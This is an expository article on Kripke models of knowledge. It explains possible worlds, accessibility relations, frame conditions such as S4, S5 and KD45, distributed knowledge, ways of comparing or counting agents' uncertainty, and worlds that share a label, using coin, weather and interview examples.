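# Kripke models of knowledge: representing an agent's uncertainty by possible worlds

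## Worlds, labels, accessibility and the actual world

A Kripke model is a mathematical structure that represents what an agent knows through the possibilities she cannot rule out. It contains a set of possible worlds, a label on each world that records which basic facts hold there, and an accessibility relation, which links each world to all the worlds the agent could not rule out if she were in it. The agent knows something when it is true in every world she cannot rule out. The model usually also marks one world as the actual one.

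The models are named after the American logician Saul Kripke, who published them in 1963 as a theory of necessity and possibility. A year earlier the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had applied much the same idea to knowledge in his book *Knowledge and Belief*. Epistemic logic grew out of Hintikka's book and is now studied as much in computer science and economics as in philosophy.

### A coin under a cup

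Someone shakes a coin in a cup, turns the cup over on a table and leaves it there. The coin shows heads, but Ann, who is sitting at the table, has not seen it.

Only one fact matters in modelling Ann's uncertainty, p: "the coin shows heads". Since p can be true or false, the model has two worlds: h, where p is true, and t, where p is false. If Ann is in h, nothing she has seen rules out t, so an arrow runs from h to t. If she is in t, nothing she has seen rules out h, so an arrow runs from t to h. Each world also has an arrow to itself, because Ann cannot rule out the situation she is in. The coin did land heads, so h is marked as the actual world. This mark is for the reader of the model. Ann has no access to it, since otherwise she would not be uncertain about the coin.

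Despite its name, a world settles only what the chosen vocabulary can express, so h leaves open the weather, the year on the coin and what Ann had for breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) stresses that this is an idealisation. The modeller fixes the full list of basic propositions at the outset, so Ann can neither become aware of a new one later nor temporarily lose awareness of one. Hintikka preferred to speak of scenarios, and wrote that calling them possible worlds "is a symptom of intellectual megalomania", but the term remained in use (quoted in Hendricks and Symons 2006, *Where's the Bridge?*).

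### The definitions

Without its labels, the coin model consists of two points and four arrows. Logicians call this structure a frame and define the other notions in terms of it.

- A *frame* is a pair (W, R). W is a non-empty set of worlds. R, the accessibility relation, is a set of ordered pairs of worlds: (w, v) belongs to R, or wRv for short, when the agent in w cannot rule v out. The accessible set R(w) contains every v such that wRv.
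- A *model* M is a triple (W, R, V). The valuation V assigns to each basic proposition the set of worlds at which it is true.
- A *pointed model* is a pair (M, w), where w is the world that the modeller marks as actual.

Some authors instead let V assign a set of propositions to each world, and this set is literally the world's label. Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023) point out in *Notes to Epistemic Logic* that the two versions are equivalent. For the coin, W = {h, t}, R = {(h, h), (h, t), (t, h), (t, t)} and V(p) = {h}, and the pointed model is (M, h).

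The formulas are the basic propositions and whatever one can build from them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and the knowledge operator K; "or" and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations. Write M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of model M". Four clauses then fix the truth of every formula at every world:

- M, w ⊨ p exactly when w is in V(p), for a basic proposition p;
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ exactly when φ is not true at w;
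- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when φ and ψ are both true at w;
- M, w ⊨ Kφ exactly when M, v ⊨ φ for every v in R(w).

Only the last clause looks beyond w. Belief works the same way, with an operator B and an accessibility relation of its own.

At h, Kp is false because R(h) = {h, t} and p is false at t. K¬p is also false at h, because p is true at h. So Ann does not know whether the coin shows heads. Kp is false at t for the same reason as at h, so ¬Kp is true at both worlds and K¬Kp is true at h. This means Ann knows that she doesn't know the coin shows heads. The four arrows that represent her uncertainty about the coin also determine what she knows about her own knowledge, to any depth.

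Gabriel Uzquiano's lecture notes *Epistemic Logic* use a model with the same structure for a lost phone. In one world a thief took it, and in the other its owner mislaid it. In both worlds she had it last night, so she knows that she had it then, but she does not know whether it was stolen.

Suppose Ann now looks under the cup. The worlds keep their labels and the mark stays on h, but the two arrows between h and t disappear, leaving R(h) = {h} and R(t) = {t}. Kp is now true at h, and K¬p is true at t.

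### Fewer worlds, less uncertainty

The peek reduced Ann's accessible set from two worlds to one. This illustrates the guiding idea of the whole approach, which is that an agent is less uncertain when there are fewer worlds she cannot rule out. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, describes knowledge in Hintikka's sense as the elimination of uncertainty. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *A Model for Knowledge*, illustrate the idea with poker, where the worlds are the possible deals. A player starts with every deal that fits the cards in her hand and rules some out as play goes on. If Bob holds the ace of spades in all the deals that remain, she knows that he holds it.

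When one accessible set lies inside another, any basic fact that is true throughout the larger set is also true throughout the smaller one, so an agent never loses knowledge of basic facts by losing worlds. She can, however, lose knowledge about what she knows. Before the peek, Ann knew that she did not know the coin showed heads. Afterwards she knows that it shows heads, so she no longer has that earlier knowledge. Comparing two sets that merely overlap requires some measure of uncertainty, because neither set contains the other.

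### Two readings of the arrows

"Cannot rule out" has carried a good deal of weight so far, and people mean two different things by it.

On Hintikka's reading, v is accessible from w when v is *compatible with what the agent knows* in w, meaning that nothing she knows in w is false in v. David Lewis had this reading in mind when he described the accessible worlds as those that "might, for all he knows, be his world" (quoted in Uzquiano).

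On the other reading, v is accessible from w when the agent *has the same information in both worlds*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reading back to at least a 1984 paper by Lehmann and says it is especially common in theoretical economics and computer science. Those who use it call such worlds indistinguishable. The word is slightly unfortunate because, as Fagin and colleagues remark, the agent realises that the two worlds are different. She has too little information to tell which of them she is in.

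The two readings give the same four arrows for Ann and her coin, but they differ over symmetry. Sameness of information is symmetric, since if Ann has the same information in w as in v, she has the same information in v as in w. *Epistemic Logic*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, argues that compatibility with knowledge is not symmetric. If a person with hands knows that she has hands, then a world in which she is a handless brain in a vat, with all the same experiences, is incompatible with her knowledge. The brain in the vat knows little beyond what its experiences are like, and the ordinary world is compatible with that knowledge. So there is an arrow from the vat world to the ordinary world, but none in the other direction.

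Anyone who accepts the second reading and takes experiences to be all the information there is must draw both arrows and conclude that nobody knows she has hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reading's requirements for knowledge as very stringent. In many applications this does no harm. In a card game, a player's information about the deal is the card she holds, so we can draw the arrows without taking a view on brains in vats.

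The first reading is closer to the ordinary word "know", but combining it with the truth clause for K gives a circular definition of knowledge, on which Ann knows p exactly when p is true in every world compatible with what Ann knows. The modeller must decide what Ann knows before drawing the arrows, so working out Kp from the arrows only recovers that decision.

Hendricks and Symons reach this circle through scepticism. If a world only has to be logically consistent, the vat worlds stay in the model and Ann knows almost nothing. A modeller who excludes them has to justify doing so. Hendricks and Symons argue that finding this justification is the same problem as defining knowledge, and they report that Hintikka thought so too.

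*Knowing the Model* (Artemov 2016) derives the accessibility relation from the facts that an agent knows at each world, but the resulting relation can imply that she knows more than she does. Whatever she knows at w is true throughout R(w), but something can be true throughout R(w) without her knowing it. Suppose a model's only world is h, where p is true but Ann does not know p. World h is compatible with everything she knows, so R(h) = {h}. Since p is true throughout R(h), the truth clause implies that Ann knows p, which contradicts the assumption. To prevent this, the model must contain, for each thing she does not know, a world that is compatible with her knowledge and in which that thing is false.

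The second reading avoids the circularity wherever someone can specify the agent's information without mentioning knowledge, as with the cards. Hendricks and Symons doubt that this helps in general, because they think the notion of information raises the same philosophical problems as the notion of knowledge. They seem to be right about the vat, since the sceptic and her opponent disagree about whether the person with hands has more information than the brain. A card in the hand raises little difficulty. Either way, what the agent can rule out is an input to a Kripke model, and the model is used to work out what follows from it.

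### What the pattern of arrows implies

Quite a lot follows from the pattern of arrows alone, without the labels. A formula is *valid in a frame* when it is true at every world of the frame under every possible labelling. The definition covers every labelling because a single one can make a principle true by luck. For example, if p is true at every world of a model, then Kp → p is also true at every world, whatever the arrows are.

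The table pairs five conditions on R with principles, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each principle is valid in a frame if and only if R meets its condition. The formula ¬K¬φ means that the agent cannot rule out φ.

| Condition on R | What it requires | Principle | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | wRw, for every w | Kφ → φ | T: what the agent knows is true |
| Serial | for every w there is some v with wRv | Kφ → ¬K¬φ | D: the agent never knows both φ and ¬φ |
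| Transitive | if wRv and vRu, then wRu | Kφ → KKφ | 4: positive introspection |
| Symmetric | if wRv, then vRw | φ → K¬K¬φ | B: if φ is true, the agent knows that she cannot rule it out |
| Euclidean | if wRv and wRu, then vRu | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | 5: negative introspection |

The principle K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) is valid in every frame, whether or not it is true of real people. It is called K, like the knowledge operator.

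The reflexive case is the easiest to prove. If R is reflexive and Kφ is true at w, then φ is true throughout R(w), which includes w, so φ is true at w. Conversely, if R is not reflexive, some world w lacks an arrow to itself. We can label the frame so that p is false at w and true everywhere else. Then p is true throughout R(w), so Kp is true at w even though p is false there, and the principle Kφ → φ fails.

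Suppose R is transitive and Kφ is true at w. If v is in R(w) and u is in R(v), then u is in R(w) by transitivity, so φ is true at u. This holds for every u in R(v), so Kφ is true at v. That in turn holds for every v in R(w), so KKφ is true at w. Conversely, suppose R is not transitive, so that for some worlds w, v and u, wRv and vRu but not wRu. Let p be true at exactly the worlds in R(w). Then Kp is true at w. But p is false at u, which is accessible from v, so Kp is false at v and KKp is false at w.

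The two introspection conditions are easier to remember when stated in terms of accessible sets. Transitivity means that whenever v is in R(w), the set R(v) lies inside R(w), so every possibility open to the agent at v is also open to her at w. The Euclidean condition means that R(w) lies inside R(v) for every such v, so she has all the possibilities at v that she has at w. If both conditions hold, her accessible set is the same in every world she cannot rule out, and she has no uncertainty about what she knows.

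Logicians name systems after the principles they combine, and all of these systems include the principle K. S4 adds T and 4, so its frames are reflexive and transitive. Hintikka favoured S4 for knowledge and, according to Uzquiano, found B and 5 implausible as principles about it. The vat example illustrates an objection he might have had to B, and there are everyday cases in which people fail to know what they do or do not know.

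S5 has T and 5, and the other principles in the table follow from these two. To see why, suppose R is reflexive and Euclidean, and that wRv. Since wRw also holds, the Euclidean condition gives vRw, so R is symmetric. If vRu also holds, the Euclidean condition applied to vRw and vRu gives wRu, so R is transitive. A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an equivalence relation. It divides the worlds into groups, and the agent can tell two worlds apart exactly when they are in different groups, which is why the model is called a partition model.

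In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zoe cannot see her yard. If there is a hen in it, she will hear clucking, but the dog never barks. The four possible worlds, one for each combination of hen and dog, form two groups, one with a hen and one without. Zoe can tell the groups apart but not the worlds within each group, so she always knows whether there is a hen and never knows whether there is a dog. Relating worlds in which an agent has the same information always produces an equivalence relation, which is why Fagin and colleagues adopt S5 for most of their applications, though they allow that other relations would suit others.

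KD45, the usual system for belief, has axioms D, 4 and 5, so its frames are serial, transitive and Euclidean. It does not require reflexivity, because beliefs can be false and an agent with a false belief has ruled out the actual world. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) follows the standard practice of using an equivalence relation for knowledge and a KD45 relation for belief.

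### Reading the diagrams

In drawings of Kripke models, worlds appear as dots or boxes with their labels inside, and a double border often marks the actual world. If R is reflexive, authors usually omit the loops from each world to itself, and if it is symmetric, they draw a plain line instead of two arrows. The *Logic 2: Modal Logic* chapter omits 24 loops from a single picture of three agents and eight worlds. In this style, the coin model is two dots joined by a line, and the line is removed after the peek.

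However, a reader has to know that the convention is in force, because a lone dot with no visible arrows may be either a world from which only that world is accessible or a world from which none is. In the first case, the agent knows every basic truth about the world. In the second, "φ is true at every accessible world" holds trivially for any φ, so by the truth clause the agent knows both that the coin shows heads and that it does not. Seriality excludes worlds of the second kind.

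### Hintikka, Kripke and the real world

Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* used model sets instead of the modern definition. These are sets of sentences that need not describe a world completely, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* notes. The book already contained the central notion of epistemic alternatives to a given state of affairs, meaning those compatible with what the person knows in it. Hintikka kept to this picture for the rest of his career. In 2007 he wrote, in a passage that Rendsvig and colleagues reproduce, that knowledge involves "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios" into those compatible with what the person knows and those incompatible with it.

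*Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I* (Kripke, 1963) is about necessity. Its model structures are triples (G, K, R), where K is the set of worlds (the letter does not stand for knowledge), R is a reflexive relation on K, and G is the member of K that Kripke calls the "real world". He reads wRv as "v is possible relative to w" and counts a formula as true in a model when it is true at G. The paper also pairs transitivity with the principle 4 and symmetry with B.

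Others introduced the relation between worlds before Kripke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* finds it in work by Montague, Hintikka and Prior from 1960 to 1962, and Prior credited Peter Geach. Kripke acknowledges in a footnote that Hintikka had discovered a similar construction. In Kripke's 1959 paper, a world was simply an assignment of truth values, so two worlds could never agree on every basic proposition. In 1963, among other changes, he separated worlds from their labels, which made such agreement possible.

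Later authors relaxed the definition by letting R be any relation, which is necessary for modelling belief, and by removing G. Van Benthem, in *Rolling down the River*, accordingly describes Kripke's model structures as what are now called frames, plus a distinguished world. Removing G did not affect Kripke's main purpose, which was to find out which formulas are valid, that is, true in all models. Any world that is not G in one model is G in another model that is otherwise the same, so a formula is true at G in every model exactly when it is true at every world in every model. *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* likewise observes that the choice of G is irrelevant in the systems discussed here.

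Which world is actual matters when the question is what a particular agent knows in a particular situation. Without a mark on the actual world, the model of Ann after her peek shows that she knows which side of the coin is up, but not which side that is. Pointed models restore the mark, though as an addition to the model and no longer as part of it. They are now the standard way to represent a situation that actions and messages can change. For instance, Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, studies plans whose goal is that certain agents come to know certain things, and each step of such a plan turns one pointed model into another. Achilleos calls any pointed model an epistemic state, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves that term for pointed models in which R is an equivalence relation.

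## Two hidden coins: comparing and counting accessible worlds

An opaque box contains a penny and a quarter. Someone tells Alice which side of the penny is up, tells Bob which side of the quarter is up, and tells Charles whether the two coins match. All three know what kind of information each person received. Baltag and Smets adapt this example from a 1981 article on quantum logic by R. I. G. Hughes in *Comparing Knowledge* (2025), and use it to ask what it takes for one person to know more than another.

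The model has four worlds, HH, HT, TH and TT, with the penny's side written first. Since there are several agents, each needs an accessibility relation and a knowledge operator of their own: R_a and K_a for Alice, R_b and K_b for Bob, R_c and K_c for Charles. Suppose both coins show heads. The accessible sets are then:

- R_a(HH) = {HH, HT}
- R_b(HH) = {HH, TH}
- R_c(HH) = {HH, TT}

Alice, Bob and Charles each have two accessible worlds, so by number they are equally uncertain. But Alice knows that the penny shows heads, Bob knows that the quarter does, and Charles knows that the coins match, and none of them knows either of the other two facts. No one's set of accessible worlds contains another's. "Fewer accessible worlds mean less uncertainty" can therefore be read in two ways, as comparing sets by containment or by size, and the two comparisons can give different results.

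### Pooling what several agents know

Alice's information excludes TH and TT, and Bob's excludes HT and TT, so if they tell each other what they know, only HH is left. In general, a world is accessible to a group G only if no member can rule it out, so the group's accessible set R_G(w) is the intersection of its members' accessible sets. The group has *distributed knowledge* of φ when φ is true in every world in R_G(w).

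For Alice and Bob, {HH, HT} ∩ {HH, TH} = {HH}. The other two pairs also get {HH}. However the coins lie, each pair's intersection contains only the actual world, so any two of the three can work out the answer together without the third.

Agents who pool their knowledge may still be left with some uncertainty. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) describes two mothers whose daughters are each at either the playground or the library. A girl who is at the playground without the other has to phone her mother. Neither phone rings, so each mother can rule out one of the four possibilities, that her own daughter is alone at the playground. If the mothers talk, they can rule out both of these and conclude that the girls are together, but they still don't know where.

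Distributed knowledge is hypothetical, because nobody has to have said anything yet. There is some disagreement over what kind of sharing the hypothesis allows. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, contrast the intersection definition with a stricter one, on which a group has distributed knowledge only of what follows from formulas that its members know and could state. Whatever meets the stricter definition also meets the intersection definition. The reverse can fail if Alice has excluded one world, Bob has excluded another, and no formula distinguishes the two worlds, since neither of them can then put into words what they have excluded. Under the intersection definition, they can still share this information, because any means is allowed, including, as Galimullin and Kuijer suggest, a "Vulcan mind-meld". The two definitions agree for the coins, because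 Alice can say "the penny shows heads" and Bob can say "the quarter shows heads".

### When one accessible set lies inside another

Now let a and b be any two agents. If R_a(w) ⊆ R_b(w), then a knows at w everything that b knows at w.

To prove this, suppose K_bφ is true at w. Then φ is true at every world in R_b(w), by the truth clause for K. Every world in R_a(w) is also in R_b(w), so φ is true at every world in R_a(w), and K_aφ is true at w.

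The proof works for any accessibility relations, reflexive or not, and for any formula φ, including formulas about what somebody knows. It also works for groups, with R_G in place of an individual's relation. For example, the set of worlds accessible to Alice and Bob as a group is {HH}, which is a subset of Charles's {HH, TT}, so together they know everything he knows.

Baltag and Smets (2021), in *Learning What Others Know*, write a ⪯ b for "a knows at least as much as b" and define it to hold at w when a's accessible set is included in b's. The notation can be confusing because the agent on the "smaller" side knows more. They explain that the strongest thing an agent knows at w is that the actual world is in her accessible set. Everything else she knows follows from this claim, and a smaller set makes the claim stronger.

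The converse needs an extra assumption. Suppose some world v is in R_a(w) but not in R_b(w). If some formula is true throughout R_b(w) and false at v, then b knows that formula at w and a does not. We can build such a formula whenever R_b(w) is finite and each world in it differs from v on some formula. For each world in R_b(w), take a formula that is true there and false at v, and join these formulas with "or". So the converse holds in every finite model whose worlds all have different labels. In the coin box, HT is accessible to Alice but not to Bob. The formula "the quarter shows heads" is false at HT, and Bob knows it but Alice does not.

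It can fail when two worlds carry the same label. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi (2011), in *Reasoning about local properties in modal logic*, give an example with two such worlds, where for one agent each world is accessible only from the other. The worlds agree on every formula, so everything this agent believes in either world is true there. A second agent, for whom each world is accessible only from itself, believes exactly the same formulas, although at each world the two agents' accessible sets have no member in common.

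The converse holds if we consider every labelling of the frame, not only the one we started with. Let p be true at exactly the worlds in R_b(w). Then b knows p at w, and if a knows it too, R_a(w) must lie inside R_b(w). *Simple Axioms for Local Properties* (Balbiani, van der Hoek and Kuijer, 2023) says that a principle *locally defines* a property when it holds at a world under every labelling if and only if the world has the property. So K_bφ → K_aφ locally defines the inclusion of a's accessible set in b's.

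Adopting K_bφ → K_aφ as an axiom would make a at least as well informed as b in every world of the model, so every agent would know this. In 2009, van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi introduced a local alternative, a formula for "knows at least as much as" that can be true in one world and false in another. Baltag and Smets extended it to groups, which lets them ask whether agents know how their knowledge compares.

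### Do agents know who knows more?

In the original box, the comparisons are the same in all four worlds. For a more interesting case, Baltag and Smets add a public announcement that the coins do not both show tails. This removes TT for everyone, leaving these accessible sets:

| Actual world | Alice | Bob | Charles |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | {HH, HT} | {HH, TH} | {HH} |
| HT | {HH, HT} | {HT} | {HT, TH} |
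| TH | {TH} | {HH, TH} | {HT, TH} |

Suppose the actual world is TH. Alice has heard that the penny shows tails, so she can infer that the quarter shows heads. She knows strictly more than Bob, and she knows that she does, because TH is the only world she cannot rule out. Bob cannot rule out HH, in which neither of them knows everything the other knows, so he does not know that Alice knows strictly more than he does.

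If the actual world is HH, neither Alice nor Bob is ahead, but neither of them knows this. Alice thinks it possible that the quarter shows tails and Bob has worked out how both coins landed, and Bob likewise thinks it possible that the penny shows tails and Alice has worked out both.

Alice's position at TH was no accident of the example. In S5 models, an agent who knows at least as much as another always knows that she does. Suppose R_a(w) ⊆ R_b(w), and let v be any world in R_a(w). Then

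R_a(v) ⊆ R_a(w) ⊆ R_b(w) ⊆ R_b(v).

The first inclusion holds by positive introspection for a, in the form given earlier, and the second is the assumption. The third holds by negative introspection for b, which applies because v is also in R_b(w). So a's set lies inside b's at every world she cannot rule out, which means she knows that she knows at least as much as b.

The less informed agent may not know that another agent knows everything he does. Baltag and Smets compare him to someone who typically has no idea that a hacker has copied his data. But in S5, an agent who does not know at least as much as another always knows this. At TH, Bob knows that Alice has some information he lacks, but he doesn't know whether he has any that she lacks. Baltag and Smets prove that when two agents have exactly the same knowledge, this is common knowledge between them, meaning that both know it, both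 know that both know it, and so on without end. When their knowledge differs, that is also common knowledge between them.

An agent can know more than each of the others without knowing more than all of them combined. At TH, Alice knows more than Bob and more than Charles. But if Bob and Charles pooled their information, they would get {HH, TH} ∩ {HT, TH} = {TH}, which is also the set of worlds Alice considers possible.

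Outside S5, a group that knows at least as much as another may not know that it does. Baltag and Smets concede that it is rather unrealistic for the better-informed group always to know its position, and they use a four-world S4 model to show that it need not without negative introspection. Two worlds are enough to show this. Suppose that only the penny matters and that Alice has no information about it. If it shows heads, Bob has seen this and knows it. If it shows tails, he has misread it as heads, so he doesn't know which side is up but thinks he does. When the penny shows tails, Alice and Bob therefore both have the accessible set {H, T}, and she knows at least as much as he does. She doesn't know this, because she can't rule out that the penny shows heads, in which case Bob knows more.

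Alice's introspection is perfect in this example, but Bob does not know what he doesn't know, so the chain of inclusions breaks at its last step. Whether an agent can be sure of her superiority therefore depends partly on how well the *other* agent knows the limits of his knowledge. It seems a lot to expect people to know those limits well in ordinary life.

If Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does, then Alice knows this too. The proof assumes only that whatever an agent knows is true. Since Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does, it is true, so Alice knows everything Bob knows, including this.

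### Counting worlds in bits

Inclusion does not rank Alice, Bob and Charles at HH. Comparing every pair of agents requires a number, and the obvious one is the number of accessible worlds, usually on a logarithmic scale. In 1928 the American engineer Ralph Hartley proposed measuring uncertainty by the logarithm of |A|, where A is the set of possibilities still open and |A| is its size. Hartley used base 10, but later authors usually use base 2, which makes the unit the bit. In the original box, someone with no information has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, Alice, Bob and Charles have log₂ 2 = 1 bit each, and any two of them together have log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

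Because uncertainty is measured with a logarithm, an answer that halves the accessible set removes one bit. When two questions are unrelated, their numbers of possible answers multiply, so their bits add. An answer to a yes-or-no question can remove more or less than one bit. After the announcement that rules out TT, three worlds remain and everyone starts with log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If Alice then hears that the penny shows tails, she has no uncertainty left, while hearing that it shows heads removes only 0.58 bits and leaves her with one bit.

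As *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes, Hartley's measure depends only on how many outcomes remain possible, not on how likely each one is. For this reason, *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) prefers it to Shannon's entropy, the standard measure in information theory, which requires a probability for each state. The two measures give the same value when all the possibilities are equally likely.

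When accessible sets are finite, an agent who knows strictly more than another has fewer accessible worlds, because her set is a proper subset of the other's. But an agent with fewer accessible worlds doesn't necessarily know everything the other knows. Suppose the actual world is HT, and Dora has heard only that the coins do not both show heads. She has three accessible worlds, HT, TH and TT. Alice has two, HH and HT, so by this count she is less uncertain, but Dora can rule out that both coins show heads and Alice can't. Whether Alice is better informed in any useful sense depends on what someone wants to find out.

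### Adding the weather

Counting has a more serious difficulty. Suppose the modeller adds a proposition r, "it is raining", to the vocabulary. The box is in a windowless room, and nobody in the room can tell whether r is true. Each of the four worlds now splits into two, one with rain and one without, so the model has eight. At HH, whatever the weather, Alice has four accessible worlds: HH and HT, each with and without rain. Bob and Charles also have four each.

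Everyone's uncertainty appears to have doubled from one bit to two. Alice and Bob could previously reduce their uncertainty from one bit to zero by talking, but now two worlds, or one bit, remain even after they have told each other everything. The only change is that the modeller has lengthened the list of propositions. Nobody has forgotten anything or become less certain about the coins. With ten such added propositions, each independent of the others and unobservable, Alice would have 2,048 accessible worlds.

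In this case, each agent gains one bit, so the differences between them stay the same. But suppose the modeller instead adds "the quarter shows a head that faces the door", which nobody knows to be true or false unless they know that the quarter shows tails. This splits each world where the quarter shows heads into two and leaves the other worlds unchanged. At HH, whichever way the head faces, Alice and Charles now have three accessible worlds each, and Bob has four. Their information hasn't changed, but by this count Bob is now the most uncertain of the three.

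Inclusion is more robust. Adding a proposition that nobody has any information about splits the worlds in everyone's accessible sets in the same way, so a set that was inside another stays inside it. This changes if an agent has information about the new proposition. Suppose the actual world is TH and Alice knows more than Bob, but Bob's umbrella is still wet, so he knows that it is raining. Once r is in the vocabulary, he knows something that Alice doesn't, so she no longer knows more than he does. This seems right, since "everything Bob knows" ought to include the weather if the weather is under discussion. Baltag and Smets regard knowing more about everything as hard to achieve, and are working on comparisons relative to a topic.

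One response to the difficulty is to measure knowledge instead of uncertainty. Straccia and Casini (2024), in *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures*, consider a measure that takes the number of basic propositions and subtracts the logarithm of the number of worlds still open. For Alice this gives 2 − 1 = 1 before the modeller adds the proposition about rain and 3 − 2 = 1 afterwards, so adding an irrelevant proposition that she knows nothing about doesn't change her score. The score still depends on which propositions the modeller includes, however, because adding one that she does know about raises it. If the modeller instead adds "the lamp is on", and Alice can see that it is, her score rises to 3 − 1 = 2, though she already knew this.

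A count of accessible worlds depends on the labels the modeller has chosen, so it makes little sense to ask how many bits of uncertainty Alice has without saying what they are about. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's 1952 theory, which does not use Kripke models, also assigns an amount of information to a sentence *in a particular language*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* treats that theory as the natural starting point for the subject.

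Once a question has been chosen, uncertainty about it can be measured by counting the different answers that the accessible worlds give. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* does this for a voter in two referendums and a coercer who wants to know how she voted. The voter is safest when the coercer cannot rule out any of the four combinations of votes, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the votes, however many other facts vary between the states. Applied to the box, this method restores the original result of one bit in all three cases. Alice's four worlds in the model with rain give only two answers to "How do the coins lie?", and so do Bob's four in the model with the head that faces the door. The textbook chapter in *Logic 2: Modal Logic* builds the same restriction into the model by making worlds only as specific as the questions of interest require.

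### Learning that ends knowledge

Now suppose that both coins show heads and Bob opens the original box and looks at the penny while Alice and Charles watch him. His accessible set shrinks from {HH, TH} to {HH}, so he now knows that the penny shows heads. Before he looked, he knew that he did not know this. He has lost that knowledge, as Ann did when she looked under the cup.

Bob has lost some knowledge even though his new accessible set lies inside his old one. This does not contradict the result about inclusion, because the proof compared two agents in a single model, where φ has a single truth value at each world. Bob before and Bob after belong to two different models. "Bob does not know that the penny shows heads" is true at HH in the first and false at HH in the second, so its truth throughout the old accessible set does not guarantee its truth throughout the new one. The inference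 still works for "the penny shows heads", which has the same truth value at HH in both models.

Alice also loses some knowledge when Bob looks, although her accessible set remains {HH, HT}. She used to know that Bob did not know whether the penny was heads or tails. This is no longer true, so she no longer knows it, and she now knows that he does know. Neither of them has forgotten anything. Both can still know that Bob was ignorant *before he opened the box*, but that is a proposition about an earlier time, which the language of the model cannot express.

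This also limits what agents can do with pooled knowledge. Suppose Bob had left the box shut, and consider the sentence "the quarter shows heads and Alice does not know that it does". Bob knows this, so it is distributed knowledge between him and Alice. But Alice can never know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. If Bob tells her the sentence, it stops being true. Galimullin and Kuijer conclude that distributed knowledge consists of what the members of a group could learn about how things stood before they shared anything. They add that sharing as much as possible may not be the best strategy for agents who want to end up knowing something that is still true.

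## A weather report: different worlds with the same label

Every world in the coin box had its own label, so we could safely treat a world and its label as the same thing. In general they differ, and a small example in *A Model for Knowledge* shows why. The example has two agents, three worlds and one proposition, p, which stands for "it is sunny in San Francisco".

| World | Sunny? | Agent 1 cannot rule out | Agent 2 cannot rule out |
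|---|---|---|---|
| s | yes | s, t | s, u |
| t | no | s, t | t |
| u | yes | u | s, u |

The example comes without a story, but we can supply one. Agent 2 is in San Francisco and can see the sky. If it is sunny, she sends agent 1 a message, which may get lost. Otherwise she sends nothing. Both agents know this arrangement. In s it is sunny and the message got lost, in u it is sunny and the message arrived, and in t it is not sunny. If agent 1 has no message, he cannot tell s from t. On a sunny day agent 2 cannot tell s from u, because she doesn't know whether her message arrived.

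Suppose s is the actual world. Five claims are true there:

- p: it is sunny.
- ¬K_1 p: agent 1 does not know that it is sunny, because he cannot rule out t.
- K_2 p: agent 2 knows that it is sunny, because p is true at both s and u.
- K_1(K_2 p ∨ K_2 ¬p): agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny. At s she knows that it is, and at t she knows that it isn't.
- ¬K_2 ¬K_1 p: agent 2 does not know that agent 1 is ignorant. She cannot rule out u, where he knows that it is sunny.

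The fourth claim means that if agent 2 is reliable, agent 1 knows he could find out about the weather by asking her.

Since s and u have the same label, a modeller might try to replace them with a single sunny world, x. She then has to decide whether agent 1 can tell x from t. If he can, he knows at x that it is sunny, and the second claim fails. If he can't, he is ignorant in the only sunny world, so agent 2 knows that agent 1 is ignorant, and the fifth claim fails. The model needs both worlds because agent 2 is uncertain whether agent 1 knows the weather. Kripke's 1959 semantics did not allow a model like this.

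Van Ditmarsch and colleagues need different worlds with the same label for a similar reason. Bob is going to be late for a job interview with Alice, so he leaves a message asking Carol to warn Alice. Carol does not get the message in time, but Bob cannot rule out that she did. The model therefore has one world where Alice knows that Bob is late and another, with the same label, where she does not.

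### How many worlds can share a label?

A single agent never needs two accessible worlds with the same label if her accessibility relation is an equivalence relation. The basic facts are the same at both worlds, and she knows the same things at both because the same worlds are accessible from each, so the modeller can drop one. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer point out in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed* that this no longer works with several agents. Distinguishing two worlds may then require a formula about knowledge.

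There is no upper limit on how many different worlds can share a label. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020) describes an endless chain of worlds, numbered from 0, with a single proposition p that is false at the even numbers and true at the odd ones. Agent a cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Agent b cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. World 0 is the only one where b knows that p is false. World 1 is therefore the only p-world where a cannot rule out that b knows this. World 2 is the only world without p where b cannot rule out being in world 1, and each later world can be singled out in the same way. Every world in the chain thus satisfies some formula that is false at all the others, even though there are only two labels.

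### When a copy is redundant

Some worlds with the same label really are redundant, and logicians identify them with a notion called bisimulation. A relation Z between worlds is a *bisimulation* if three conditions hold whenever Z links w to w′:

- w and w′ have the same label;
- for every agent a and every v in R_a(w), there is some v′ in R_a(w′) such that Z links v to v′;
- for every agent a and every v′ in R_a(w′), there is some v in R_a(w) such that Z links v to v′.

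Two worlds, in the same model or in different ones, are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation links them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* explains informally that what one can "see" along the arrows from one world mimics what one can see from the other. The worlds s and u are not bisimilar, because agent 1 has an arrow from s to t, but his only arrow from u leads back to u, which has a different label from t.

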